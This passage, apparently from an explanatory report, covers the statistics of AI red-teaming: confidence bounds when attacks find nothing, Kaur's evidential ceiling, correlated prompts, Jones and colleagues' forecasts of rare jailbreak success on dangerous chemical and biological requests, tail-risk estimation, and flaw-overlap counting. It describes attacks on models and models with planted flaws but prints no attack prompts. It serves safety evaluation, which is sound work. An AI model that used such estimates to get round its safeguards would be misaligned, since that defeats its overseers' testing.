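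Their guarantee also depends on the tasks in the sample, and red teamers' prompts are a poor sample of what users ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to simulate, before a model is released, how people will use it. The simulation predicted rates of misbehaviour better than data chosen for being adversarial did. But a sample of ordinary use may contain very few skilled attackers, whom red teams are supposed to stand in for.

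### When testing finds nothing

Testers who find no flaws have no overlap or single reports to work with, but they can still use the rule of three. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, then n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. After n failures, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n. For FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, this bound is the 0.3% mentioned earlier.

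In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a clean result can prove. The paper is a preprint from a single researcher at a security firm's laboratory, but its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and easy to check.

Her main example is a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. If none produces a harmful answer, the model's rate of harmful answers to such prompts is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, with 95% confidence. But a model that gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in 1,000 still has a 59.4% chance of giving none on the benchmark.

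Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* as the most that one result can shift someone's beliefs for a given testing budget. She compares a more dangerous model with one that gives harmful answers half as often. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 prompts without a harmful answer lower the probability that the tested model is the more dangerous one from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 44%. Shifting the odds tenfold at those rates would take about 4,600 prompts, and about 46,000 if both rates were ten times lower.

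She writes that, at a 1% rate, finding no harmful answers carries 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one. This isn't surprising, because both results favor the same hypothesis. The two hypotheses predict 5.2 and 2.6 harmful answers out of 520, so even one harmful answer suggests that the lower rate is the true one, and zero suggests it more strongly.

Her most useful argument for red teaming is that a test is informative only if it succeeds more often on unsafe systems than on safe ones. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1), which would take about 4,400 prompts of the 0.1% kind. If it breaks 90% of both, a failure gives no information about which kind of model this is. With 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns in a row are weaker evidence than one failure of the first kind.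 (These rates are illustrations, not measurements.)

The same reasoning applies to successes, so the number of hours AISI needs to break a model is more informative than the fact that it succeeds.

Testers can find out how often a campaign breaks unsafe models by trying it on models they know to be unsafe, such as one with a planted flaw. Finding out how often it breaks safe models is harder, because somebody has to judge a model safe without relying on the same campaign.

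All of these estimates assume that tries are independent. If an expert writes 100 prompts, adjusting each in response to the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one try. Benchmark prompts often come from shared templates, so their results can also be correlated. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones.

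### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

A prompt that fails to produce a harmful answer may have come close. Jones and colleagues can therefore make forecasts even when no prompt in a test produces a harmful answer, by extending the trend in the ten prompts most likely to produce one.

In their model, the negative logarithm of the most effective prompt's success rate shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most effective of 100 prompts works 0.1% of the time and the most effective of 1,000 works 1% of the time. The negative logarithm has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Reducing it by a third again gives 3.1, so the most effective of 10,000 prompts should work about 4.6% of the time, and the most effective of 100,000 about 13%.

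The researchers tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The forecasts also helped a little in choosing between two models to use as an automated attacker. With them, the researchers picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice.

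These forecasts assume that later prompts resemble the earlier ones, and Jones and colleagues say they didn't study attackers who adapt. The method can fail even without such attackers. When *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

Developers can also measure rare behaviour more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model's internals so that harmful answers become common, count them, and then correct for the adjustment. Outsiders who have only a chat window can't do this because they can't change the internals. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least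 one such answer.

Both methods require someone to say which behaviour to look for. They can help a developer judge how bad a suspected flaw might become, but not discover one that nobody has thought of.

### The missing overlap data

No AI red-teaming exercise seems to have published the overlap data that capture–recapture needs, though some have come close. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on the same scenarios, but didn't report how many both succeeded in. The attack that GPT-Red and a hackathon team both found is a single match, and there is no full list of what either found. The repeated runs on models with planted flaws show how often an automated auditor finds the same flaw twice, but the researchers already knew how many flaws there were.

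Publishing the numbers would reveal very little to attackers. For capture–recapture, a developer needs to publish only how many flaws each team found and how many the teams found in common, preferably broken down by severity and area. For Good–Turing and discovery curves, it needs to publish how many flaws testers reported once, twice, three times and so on. Most of the work is in deciding which findings describe the same flaw.

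If two internal teams and an external one tested the same system, the overlaps between their lists would help show whether outsiders find different flaws, even without a good estimate of the total. A gap like the one in the table above, between 13 shared flaws and 5, would suggest that they do. With lists of 30 flaws, chance alone moves the gap by about 4 in either direction, so it would take several such exercises to be confident.
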